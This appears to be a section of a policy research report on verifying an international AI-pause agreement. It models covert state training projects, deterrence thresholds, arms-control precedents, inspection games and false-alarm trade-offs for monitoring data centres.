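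Under the square-root assumption, the hidden project would do its own research at about 16% of the leader's speed. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is slower, at 13% of the leader's speed for the same capability, but it catches up within a year. Most of the difference between a year and a decade must therefore come from something other than the initial share of compute.

The share matters more later on, because a hidden stock grows only if the state can keep diverting chips, while Gan's follower can draw on a national stock that doubles every six months. Under Plan A, nearly all new chips go to monitored sites. If the verifier can rely on that, the hidden project doesn't speed up as Gan's follower does. To get the same acceleration, the state would have to misuse declared chips, which auditors at the sites would have a much better chance of noticing.

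Leaked algorithms account for more of the disagreement. In Gan's model, leaks provide four-fifths of the follower's initial progress, and without them the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about 29 months instead of 12. Plan A would make AI research public, so a hidden project could read about every advance. To limit this, the plan would slow the development of new algorithms and get most of its progress from more monitored chips, which a covert project can't copy. One of the plan's writers estimates that 38% of all progress would still leak in a usable form, compared with 7% if the two governments kept algorithms as secret as they could. If leaks supplied 38% of what the hidden project needed, the nine and a half years above would fall to about six.

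Gan's diffusion term may overstate how much a small project gains from diffusion, since it closes the same share of the gap however few chips the follower has. A project with 500,000 H100e could read how a rival trained a model on 20 million and still be unable to repeat the run for years. But it might learn enough to train a smaller model that was nearly as good.

The two estimates also end at different points. Gan measures the time until the follower passes a paused leader, and he acknowledges that this may not be decisive. In his own example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader. But it then slows down because it has nobody to learn from, and the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to surpass human experts in every field. AI Futures Project measures the time until the cheater has a decisive strategic advantage, which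 takes much longer. Under a treaty with a fixed ceiling, the time to measure would be far shorter than either, since 500,000 H100e can perform 10^26 FLOP in six days.

Gan's definition is right if even a temporary lead is useful, for example in breaking into the other side's computer networks. Plan A's is better if only superhuman AI would change the balance of power. A cautious verifier would plan for the shorter time, because it can't predict what a moderately better model would let a rival do.

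The estimate of a decade is uncertain even within AI Futures Project. The writer who estimated the leaks sees an overall risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the governments to change course.

Kaplan's figures led two forum members to raise new doubts about Plan A. According to backslashN, publishing algorithms was safe under the plan because every cluster large enough to use them would be monitored, but this may no longer be true if frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The other member concludes that covert projects are easier than the plan allowed for, so the pause can't last as long.

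Nesov thinks the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He points out that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, and that the strongest may have used more. He guesses that Fable 5.0, one of the company's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and thinks methods developed since then could cut that to about 10^26. A violator hiding 10,000 H100s would then need 290 days for the final run instead of two years and five months.

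## How likely detection must be for cheating not to pay

The detection probability needed to deter a state from cheating depends on how much the state would gain by succeeding and how much it would lose if the verifier caught it.

### The deterrence threshold

Let G be the state's gain from cheating undetected and L its loss if the verifier catches it, both measured against complying. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth on average

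(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is worth zero on this scale, so cheating stops paying once

p ≥ G / (G + L).

This fraction is the deterrence threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of G to L. A state that would lose three times as much as it could gain has a threshold of 25%. The threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

False alarms raise the threshold because they make complying less attractive. If the verifier wrongly punishes a compliant state with probability f, that state loses f × L on average, and the threshold becomes (G + f × L) / (G + L). For the state with three times as much to lose, a 5% false alarm probability raises the threshold from 25% to 29%. The 23% probability from the earlier example, in which the verifier acts on any one of five sources, raises it to 42%.

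A harsher penalty can offset this. If the loss were 19 times the gain instead of three times, the threshold with 5% false alarms would fall from 29% to 10%. But an honest state's expected loss from false alarms would rise from 15% to 95% of G, and it might refuse to join. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a forum post about rules for AI developers, similarly argues that larger fines deter cheating but may discourage participation, while better detection deters cheating without that drawback.

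### Denial and penalty

A detected cheater can lose what it gained (deterrence by denial), suffer an additional loss (deterrence by penalty), or both. The threshold above assumes both. If detection comes too late to undo the gain, cheating is worth G − p × L, and the threshold rises to G / L.

| Loss compared with gain | Threshold if the cheater loses its gain | Threshold if it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
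| Three times as large | 25% | 33% |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| One-ninth as large | 90% | No probability is high enough |

Denial without any penalty also needs a high detection probability, because the cheater risks only what it spent. If a covert project costs a tenth of what success would bring, the state will try unless detection is at least 90% likely. But denial has the great advantage of protecting the other side even when deterrence fails.

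Cryptographers have studied the same problem for two parties who want to compute something from their private data but don't trust each other. Cryptographers used to assume either that a party follows the rules while trying to learn what it can, or that it cheats in any way available, whatever the consequences. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) added a "covert adversary", which is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. They thought this described many political, diplomatic and business settings.

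Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of catching a cheater, which they call the deterrence factor. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation. The other picks one to use and opens the rest to check them, so a party that spoils one of ten copies escapes detection only if the other party picks that copy. With three copies, and a related safeguard also set to three, the deterrence factor is 50%. With both set to ten, it is about 90%. A protocol of the time that was secure against fully malicious parties had a comparable setting of at least 680, or perhaps 160. Tolerating some undetected cheating can therefore greatly reduce the resources needed for verification.

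In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheater who is caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. A treaty verifier would also prefer the strict version but can rarely achieve it, because a state that has already trained a model can keep a copy. The comparison with cryptography also fails if a state doesn't mind being caught, or if it can pass off the evidence as a malfunction.

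### Would a government weigh the odds this way?

The threshold assumes that the state compares expected payoffs, knows its chance of detection and expects a penalty if caught, and that any detection would come in time. Each of these assumptions can be wrong.

Most evidence on how people respond to such risks comes from crime. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review for a US military project on strategic deterrence, reports that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for those committed in the heat of the moment. A covert training project takes months of planning, so it is more like burglary. But the leaders who decide on it may not bear the country's losses. If the country would lose three times what it could gain, but its leader expects to feel all of the gain and only half of the loss, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. For a cautious leader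 who counts the country's full loss double, the threshold is 14%. The verifier probably won't know which kind of leader it faces.

A state may also misjudge its chance of detection, as offenders do. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences, but drivers gradually realised that the police still caught few offenders, and the rate returned to its earlier level. A new treaty might similarly deter more cheating in its first years than after a state had got away with some minor breaches. A state may instead underestimate its chance of detection. If it believes the probability is 20% when it is actually 60%, it may cheat, and the verifier can correct the mistake only by revealing something about its methods.

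### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long found that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. Nagin's review of this research, *Deterrence*, goes further and argues that the certainty of being caught is the deterrent. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls this certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", but it takes the claim from an earlier essay by Nagin, so it isn't independent support.

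The formula predicts a milder version of this result. Raising either p or L by a tenth increases the expected penalty by a tenth, but raising p also makes the cheater less likely to keep its gain. When gain and loss are equal, a small percentage increase in p reduces the expected payoff from cheating by twice as much as the same percentage increase in L. When the loss is nine times the gain, the effect of raising p is only 11% larger.

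The evidence on crime suggests a much larger difference. Of the five studies that Nagin finds most convincing, three found no clear effect from heavier punishment. One of these examined longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and the other two looked at young people who reached the age at which adult courts would try them. The fourth study found that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, reduced arrests in the affected group by about 20%. In the fifth, courts got people to pay overdue fines by threatening a short but nearly certain spell in jail. A nearly certain punishment therefore has to be unpleasant to deter people, but it need not be severe.

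Nagin thinks arrest itself may deter people, whatever the sentence, because it damages their standing with family, friends and employers. A government caught breaking a treaty could similarly lose the trust of allies and trading partners before anyone imposed sanctions. How much it would care is uncertain, and it might care very little if it expected to become far more powerful.

These findings give only weak guidance about states. Researchers can compare thousands of offenders, but few states have faced a choice between keeping an arms treaty and cheating on it. Criminal sentences in these studies also varied much less than the possible responses to a treaty violation, which range from a protest to a war. A state can retaliate against those who punish it, and no court has authority over both sides. Even for individuals, the effects are often small. Tyler cites a study in which differences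 in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use, and an estimate that a risk below roughly 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. Treaty designers have no good reason to apply that 30% threshold to governments.

### From detection to punishment

Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a chain of probabilities, from apprehension to conviction to sentence, and a treaty has a similar chain. Suppose the verifier has an 80% chance of finding a violation, a 70% chance of convincing its government, and a 50% chance that the government then acts. The chance that the violator is punished is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. That is barely enough to deter the state with a 25% threshold and far too little to deter one with a 50% threshold.

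The last of these probabilities may be the lowest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. Research on AI verification often leaves open what should follow detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and doesn't specify what response would deter cheating.

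A response is even harder to predict when several states have to agree on it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) derives the same threshold for a state considering an attack on an alliance, with p as the chance of retaliation. The alliance's voting rule affects that chance. Suppose each of four members has an 80% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10% chance after a false alarm.

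| Votes needed | Chance of retaliation after an attack | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | Over 99% | 34% |
| Three of four | 82% | 0.4% |
| All four | 41% | 0.01% |

If each member can veto the response, a state with a 50% threshold will attack. Aambø simulated many such alliances and found that a majority rule usually best balances credible retaliation against accidental escalation. The calculation assumes that members decide independently, but allies share intelligence and influence each other. The same arithmetic would apply to a treaty council voting on penalties for a covert AI project.

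Only detection in time for a response counts towards the threshold. The five sources described earlier have an 83% chance of finding a site within a year, but a 14% chance of finding it within a month. A state with a 25% threshold would therefore do better to comply if its project needed a year, but could expect to gain from cheating if the project needed a month.

### An agreement as a game

Gan uses game theory to examine when two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause AI development. Each country either pauses or secretly advances, and there are four possible payoffs.

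| What happens | Symbol | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other side doesn't answer | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other side advances | S | 0.6 |

The payoffs come from assuming that each country values survival at 1 and full control over the future at 4, and would have half the control if both pause or both advance. The assumed chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

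If the leader finds a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries end up in the race. A country that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't. Complying is at least as good when

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

With a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5, the earlier threshold is 32%. A cheater who is caught faces no fines or sanctions, but it is denied its advantage and also loses the benefits of the pause, which are worth more to it than the advantage. A rate of 0.032 findings a month is enough to bring the probability of detection to 32% within the twelve months that the follower initially needs to catch up. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months.

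The leader's threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible here because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and staying paused is worth only 0.6. Gan also models the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join a race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower at first. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement lasts only until month 10.4.

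Even when the threat is credible, the agreement isn't guaranteed. If each country expects the other to cheat, both do better by racing.

The 32% threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, which Gan calls "chosen game inputs, not estimates". If an unanswered advance were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the threshold would be 2.5 / 4, or 63%. If it were worth much more, the threshold would approach 100%.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

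In the game, each country pays 27 times the number of findings a month that its monitoring would produce if there were a violation. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for monitoring that would produce more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can last only while the rate needed to deter cheating stays below that limit.

The rate needed rises during the pause, because compute keeps growing and a secret programme could catch up faster.

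| Months into the pause | Findings a month needed to deter | Cost to each country | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The two rates become equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. The next table shows how the end date changes with the assumptions.

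| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would have 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
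| Equal rivals, with a twelve-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, with a six-month lead decisive | Never |

At half the cost, monitoring is still affordable in month 31.8. The game stops there because the pause is due to end after three years, which leaves too little time for a secret programme to catch up.

The example is less precise than its decimals suggest. Nobody knows how much harm a finding would do to a country, measured in the same units as national survival, and a modest change in that value moves the end date by a year or rules out the agreement altogether. The example is more useful for showing which changes help, namely cheaper monitoring, faster responses and a more valuable pause. Joint safety research makes the pause more valuable by lowering the risk of catastrophe, which raises the payoff from complying from 2.5 to 2.6 and leaves the payoff from cheating unchanged.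 Tyler reports a parallel from workplaces, where rewards tend to influence behaviour more than sanctions do.

### The secrets that inspections expose

The security risk of monitoring may be a larger obstacle than its financial cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring needed to show compliance also exposes a state's weaknesses. A state that lets in enough inspectors to reassure its rival may reveal enough for the rival to win a war or an arms race.

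Their model has a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Monitoring meets the transparency requirement when it makes secret arming a bad bet. In each period, an arming effort has some chance of success, and the other side rewards the state as long as it appears to comply. Suppose the effort costs 1, has a 10% chance of success and would bring 50 if it succeeded, while the reward for complying is worth 10. Cheating then brings 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 on average. The state forfeits its reward if the effort succeeds, because its new weapons become known, or if monitoring reveals a failed attempt. The detection probability therefore has to satisfy

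10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × p) ≥ 4,

which means at least 33%. If the effort had a 20% chance of success, the requirement would be 88%. States that can arm quickly need much closer watching.

Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some imperfect level of it would always support a deal. The security requirement sets an upper limit on openness, beyond which the monitoring side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. No deal is possible if that limit is below the level that transparency requires. In their online appendix, they find that the main results also hold when both sides can arm, as the United States and China could under an AI agreement.

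Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. The powers failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

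In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site in the Soviet Union, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators settled for narrower access. A sensor at one Soviet factory could show whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

In Iraq, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed visits to those sites, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That seems too strong, since a government that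 wanted to remove Saddam might have found another reason. But the case still shows that a state without banned weapons may refuse inspections to protect its security, so refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and acknowledges that the game leaves out the harm to security. Coe and Vaynman count that harm but leave out the monitoring budget, because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming or war. A simple way to combine the two approaches is to add an amount for exposed secrets to Gan's monitoring cost of 27. Adding 10 would bring the end date forward from month 18.9 to about month 9, and adding 20 would leave almost no time before it.

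An upper limit on monitoring is closer to what Coe and Vaynman describe. If neither country could safely allow monitoring that produced more than 0.045 findings a month, the agreement would fail soon after month 12, however cheap monitoring became. If inspectors learned the leader's algorithms, the follower could also catch up faster and would then need closer monitoring.

For AI, the severity of the problem would depend largely on where the chips are. Commercial data centres hold trade secrets and customers' data but may reveal little about a country's defences. A military laboratory that trains models for weapons or intelligence work is much more sensitive. Coe and Vaynman suggest that trusted third parties or better remote sensing could ease the conflict. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose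 their secrets. If those tools work, they would relax the upper limit, which a larger inspection budget can't do.

### Enough to deter, too little to reassure

A detection probability of 32% makes cheating unprofitable in Gan's example, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected. The other side can accept that risk only if it is confident that its rival won't cheat. Milburn and Watman's standard was likewise meant to deter violations, whereas Nitze's was meant to cancel the benefit of any that occurred.

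At a detection probability of exactly 32%, the agreement is also fragile. A country that believes its rival will comply is indifferent between complying and cheating, so the slightest suspicion of the rival makes racing the better choice. A modest increase in detection probability, to 40%, makes the agreement much less fragile. With these payoffs, complying then remains the better choice unless the country thinks its rival has more than a 43% chance of cheating.

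Nitze's standard would cost much more. A 90% chance of detection within twelve months requires 0.19 findings a month, which costs each country 5.2 when the whole agreement is worth 1.5. The two countries would accept the cost of at most 0.056 findings a month, which gives a 49% chance of detection within twelve months. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% for them to accept the 90% standard at the start of the pause, and by about 86% for them to accept it after two years.

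How much assurance a government needs depends on how well it thinks it understands its rival. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival will cheat despite the odds, the risk of a successful breakout is 6.8% with 32% detection and 1% with 90% detection. If it put the chance of cheating at 1%, the risk would be only about 0.7% even with 32% detection.

Inspections cannot measure how much a rival values winning. If a government thinks its rival might value an unanswered advance at 5 instead of 3.2, it needs a detection probability of 63% to be sure of deterring that rival, which is more than the two countries in the example would agree to pay for.

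## Inspection games: when and where to inspect if the other side anticipates it

The detection probabilities calculated so far assume that a violation happens regardless of the inspection plan. But a state that knows the plan can time its violation to avoid inspectors. Suppose inspectors visit ten data centres once a year each, always in the same order. The state could begin a violation at the first site as soon as the inspectors left, and would have nearly a year before they came back. If the inspectors picked a site at random for each visit, they might return the next month.

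Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish it from quality control, where inspectors look for unintentional faults.

### The two-by-two game

In the simplest inspection game, a state decides whether to violate and a verifier decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. The table adapts an example from *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013). Each cell lists the state's payoff first and the verifier's second.

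| | Verifier inspects | Verifier doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| State violates | −1, −2 | 2, −5 |
| State complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

An inspection lowers the verifier's payoff by 1 and always catches a violation. The verifier would most like there to be no violation, but would rather catch one than miss it.

No pair of fixed choices by the verifier and the state is stable. If the verifier always inspects, the state complies, and the verifier would then do better to save the cost of inspecting. If the verifier never inspects, the state violates, and the verifier would do better to inspect. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random between its two options, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its own.

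If the verifier inspects with probability q, violating is worth −q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 − 3q to the state, and complying is worth 0. These are equal when q is 2/3, which is the deterrence threshold for a gain of 2 and a loss of 1. If the state violates with probability p, inspecting is worth −2p − (1 − p) = −1 − p to the verifier, and not inspecting is worth −5p. These are equal when p is 1/4.

The 25% makes more sense as the verifier's belief about how likely the state is to cheat, because a government doesn't decide at random whether to break a treaty. If the verifier thought a violation was less likely than that, it would stop paying for inspections, and the state would then have a reason to cheat.

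Suppose the penalty rises, so that a state caught cheating loses 4 instead of 1. The inspection rate needed to keep the state indifferent falls from 67% to 33%. The state still violates 25% of the time, because that figure depends only on the verifier's payoffs. Reducing cheating in this game requires changing what inspecting is worth to the verifier. For example, halving the cost of an inspection cuts the violation rate to 12.5%.

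This result is known as the paradox of penalties. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, Tsebelis first applied it to criminal justice, arguing that heavier sentences change how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments that support only the first part of this claim. Heavier punishment reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts.

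The paradox also disappears if the inspector keeps the fine. In the general model that Kolokoltsov and colleagues present, the violation rate is

p = c / (λ × (l + f)),

where c is the cost of an inspection, λ the chance that it catches a violation, l the violator's profit and f the fine. With c and λ at 1 and l at 2, raising the fine from 1 to 4 halves the violation rate from 33% to 17%, because a larger fine makes inspecting more worthwhile. A tax office may be in this position, but a treaty verifier usually isn't.

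### Few inspections, many periods

Inspectors usually have to spread a limited number of visits over a long period. Dresher (1962) analysed this problem at RAND, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. He had in mind inspecting items from an assembly line under a limit on weapons production, and seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

In his game, the state can violate at most once. It sees every inspection and knows how many the verifier has left. The verifier catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period. The verifier scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for a missed one and 0 if there is none, and the state scores the opposite.

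Let V(n, m) be the verifier's expected score with n periods and m inspections left. If m equals n, the verifier can inspect every period, so the state complies and V is 0. If m is 0, the state violates safely and V is −1. In every other case, the next period is a two-by-two game with these scores for the verifier:

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | V(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
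| Verifier doesn't inspect | V(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The solution starts with short games and works up to longer ones. With two periods and one inspection, the scores in the "complies" column are V(1, 0) = −1 and V(1, 1) = 0. If the verifier inspects in the first period with probability x, its expected score is −x if the state complies in that period and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 if the state violates. These are equal when x = 1/3, so V(2, 1) = −1/3.

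With three periods and one inspection, the "complies" column contains V(2, 0) = −1 and V(2, 1) = −1/3. The verifier's probability now has to satisfy

−x − (1 − x)/3 = 2x − 1,

which gives x = 1/4 and V(3, 1) = −1/2. The verifier therefore inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If it doesn't, it inspects in the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. Overall, the inspection falls in the first period 25% of the time, in the second 25% and in the third 50%. The last period gets more weight because an inspection that the verifier still has in hand discourages the state from acting.

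The state violates in the first period with probability 1/4 and, if there has been no violation or inspection by then, in the second with probability 1/3. Once the verifier has used its inspection, the state always violates. Overall, the verifier catches a violation 12.5% of the time and misses one 62.5% of the time, and the state complies throughout in the remaining 25%.

Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution from which one can calculate the results for a year of monthly periods.

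| Inspections in 12 months | Chance of inspecting in the first month | Verifier's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | −0.55 |
| 6 | 41% | −0.18 |
| 9 | 49% | −0.01 |

Since the state's gain and loss are equal here, a 50% chance of inspection each month, or six inspections a year on average, would be enough to deter it. Yet a verifier with a quota of exactly six still expects a loss, because the state can count the inspections and wait until they run out. New START's limit of 18 inspections a year was a quota of this kind. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public random device to decide each time whether to inspect. The verifier would then have to budget for years with more inspections than average.

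### Announcing a random strategy

Dresher's scoring counts a caught violation as a win for the verifier. Michael Maschler, who extended the game in 1966, argued that a caught violation is usually bad for both sides, because the agreement has failed to prevent cheating. He showed that when both sides lose this way, the verifier does better by announcing its inspection probabilities in advance and sticking to them. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and consider it naturally suited to inspections.

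Suppose the verifier in the first two-by-two game commits to inspecting slightly more than two-thirds of the time. The state then does better by complying, so the violation rate falls from 25% to zero. The verifier's expected payoff improves from −1.25 to about −0.67, although it inspects about as often as before. Commitment also makes heavier penalties useful again. If the state would lose 4 when caught, the verifier can deter it by committing to inspect just over a third of the time.

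The same approach works in the three-period game. Suppose the verifier loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a caught one. Without commitment, its expected loss is 0.8. With commitment, it uses the same probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, but the state complies as long as the inspection is still to come. The state violates only after an inspection in the first or second period, so the expected loss falls to 0.5.

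A verifier will be tempted to skip inspections if the state always complies. If the state suspects this, the verifier's announced inspection policy no longer deters it. Von Stengel therefore imagines a roulette wheel that decides in each period whether to inspect. The state can check the wheel's odds, but it must not learn the result before it decides whether to violate.

Von Stengel also extended Dresher's game to several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. He proved that the verifier's best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the state intends or has already committed undetected. With three periods, one inspection and two equally valuable violations, the verifier still inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. But compared with the game with one violation, the state's chance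 of violating in the first period rises from 1/4 to 5/12, and the verifier's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

This is convenient because the verifier rarely knows what it has missed. However, it holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward. A state that trains a forbidden model in stages may gain most from the last stage but face the same sanctions whenever the verifier catches it. The best inspection schedule would then depend on how far the training had progressed.

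### Games about the time to detection

In Dresher's game, inspectors can detect a violation only in the period when it occurs. Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger have studied violations that inspectors can still find later, such as the removal of nuclear material. In the games that Avenhaus and Krieger call "playing for time", the state tries to maximize the time between the start of a violation and its detection, and the verifier tries to minimize it.

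Suppose inspectors check one site at the end of each year and once in between, and they always recognise a violation. The best date for the extra visit is the middle of the year. Whether the state starts its violation on 1 January or just after the visit, the inspectors find it about six months later, so the verifier can announce the date without losing anything.

With N sites and k visits between the yearly checks, the expected time to detection is

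12 × N / (N + k × r) months,

where r is the chance that an inspector recognises a violation at the site. For 100 sites and perfect recognition, 100 visits a year give an average of six months, 300 give three months and 1,100 give one month. The verifier can again announce the dates, but it has to choose the sites at random and keep them secret. The formula assumes that the state starts one violation at one of the sites, and that the yearly check covers every site and never fails.

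Whether inspection dates must be secret depends on how long evidence of a violation lasts. Inspectors who visit in June can still notice that a chip went missing in March, but they can detect forbidden work that a chip did in March only if a record of it exists. A verifier could therefore count chips on announced dates, but without such records it would need surprise visits to check how the state uses them.

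Secrecy does help if the state can't tell when a check has taken place, as with some remote surveillance. Diamond (1982) models this case. With one site and one hidden check between yearly inspections, the best plan is to pick the date at random from roughly the first seven and a half months. The expected time to detection is then 12/e, or about 4.4 months, compared with six months for a visible inspection.

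In a 2005 model, Avenhaus and Canty let both sides change their plans after each visit and made false alarms harmful to both. They worked out the conditions under which the state would prefer to comply. If there are no false alarms and the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the solution is the same as in the simpler model, with evenly spaced visits when inspectors always recognize a violation.

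A finding is useful only within the response window, so the average time to detection is still not quite the right measure for effective verification. Avenhaus and Krieger also describe "critical time" games, in which the verifier succeeds only if it finds the violation before a deadline. They trace this idea to the conversion times that the IAEA uses for nuclear material. For a covert training run, the deadline would be the end of the response window, and a verifier could meet it more often by accepting a longer average delay.

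### When honest states set off alarms

If inspectors sometimes miss violations, the outcome of these games can change completely. Avenhaus and Krieger find that in Dresher's game, once the recognition probability falls below the deterrence threshold, the state is certain to violate and is equally likely to do so in any period. The verifier can then do no better than give every period the same chance of inspection.

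False alarms cause a different problem because they add up, as in the earlier sample of 100 entries. At 1% for each good chip, the chance that 300 inspections of a fully compliant state produce at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The 300 inspections produce three false alarms on average. If 1% of the chips really are in violation, the inspectors can expect about three genuine alarms as well, or six in total. But a compliant state would have six or more about 8% of the time, so a violator could plausibly blame faulty equipment. If the verifier reacts only to seven or more alarms, it accuses a compliant state about 3% of the time but acts on the violation only 39% of the time. With no false alarms, the same inspections would have detected the violation 95% of the time.

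A second check of each suspicious chip can solve most of this problem. Suppose the second test is independent of the first, also has a 1% false alarm probability, and confirms 95% of the chips that are bad. The chance of wrongly accusing a compliant state after 300 inspections is then about 3%, and the chance of detecting the violation is 94%. If both tests share a flaw, such as the same software bug, the second adds much less. Both sides would also have to agree in advance which findings count as a malfunction, or they could dispute the second result too.

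The second check uses up part of the response window. In the earlier example, the verifier had 6.5 months to find a run on 10,000 H100s and a 62% chance of succeeding. A two-week second check lowers that chance to 59%. For a run on 20,000 H100s, it lowers the chance from 41% to 32%, and a two-month check would leave no time to find the run. Verifiers therefore need laboratories and staff ready before the first alarm.

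Without a second check, the verifier may have to accept many false alarms to deter violations. Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate this with a game in which the verifier has one inspection to cover two periods. The state gains 4 from an undetected violation, loses 10 if caught and loses 3 from a false alarm. A violation shifts the inspector's measurement by 1.5 times its standard error. If the verifier limits the false alarm probability to 1%, the test detects only about 20% of violations and the state does better by cheating. To deter cheating, the verifier has to allow a false alarm probability of about 11%, at which the test detects 61% of violations. If the state would gain 6 from an undetected violation, the required false alarm probability rises to about 30%, and if it would gain 12, no false alarm probability is high enough to deter cheating.

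Such a high risk of false accusation could also discourage honest states from signing. A better measurement or a second check reduces both false alarms and missed violations, whereas moving the alarm threshold reduces one but increases the other.

### From treaty inspectors to data centres

Most practical experience with inspection games comes from nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Krieger wrote in 2020 that analysts of other treaties had underused them. An AI agreement would differ from nuclear safeguards in several ways, including how much monitoring is possible.

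Sensors at a data centre can take measurements continuously. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power monitoring detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false alarm rate when the operator did not try to hide them. A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for continuous use, because a monitor that made a decision every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining a full day's measurements reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1% per run. Monitoring still detected at least 87% of runs in the hardest case tested, in which up to 73% of the five-minute observations missed the training.

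For monitoring that continues indefinitely, *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that a test can be judged by just two averages, the time to an alarm if the state complies and the time to an alarm if it doesn't. If each day at a site counts as one test, the figures from the power study imply about 1,000 days between false alarms and just over one day to detect a run. At that rate, 100 sites would together have about 37 false alarms a year.

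The scarce resource would then be investigators. If they could follow up only 18 of the 37 alarms, they would be playing a version of Dresher's game, with alarms in place of months and investigations in place of inspections. Von Stengel mentions a similar extension, in which a random number of "suspicious events" replaces the fixed number of periods. The main difference is that the operator might not know which events had raised an alarm, so it couldn't easily tell when the investigators were busy.

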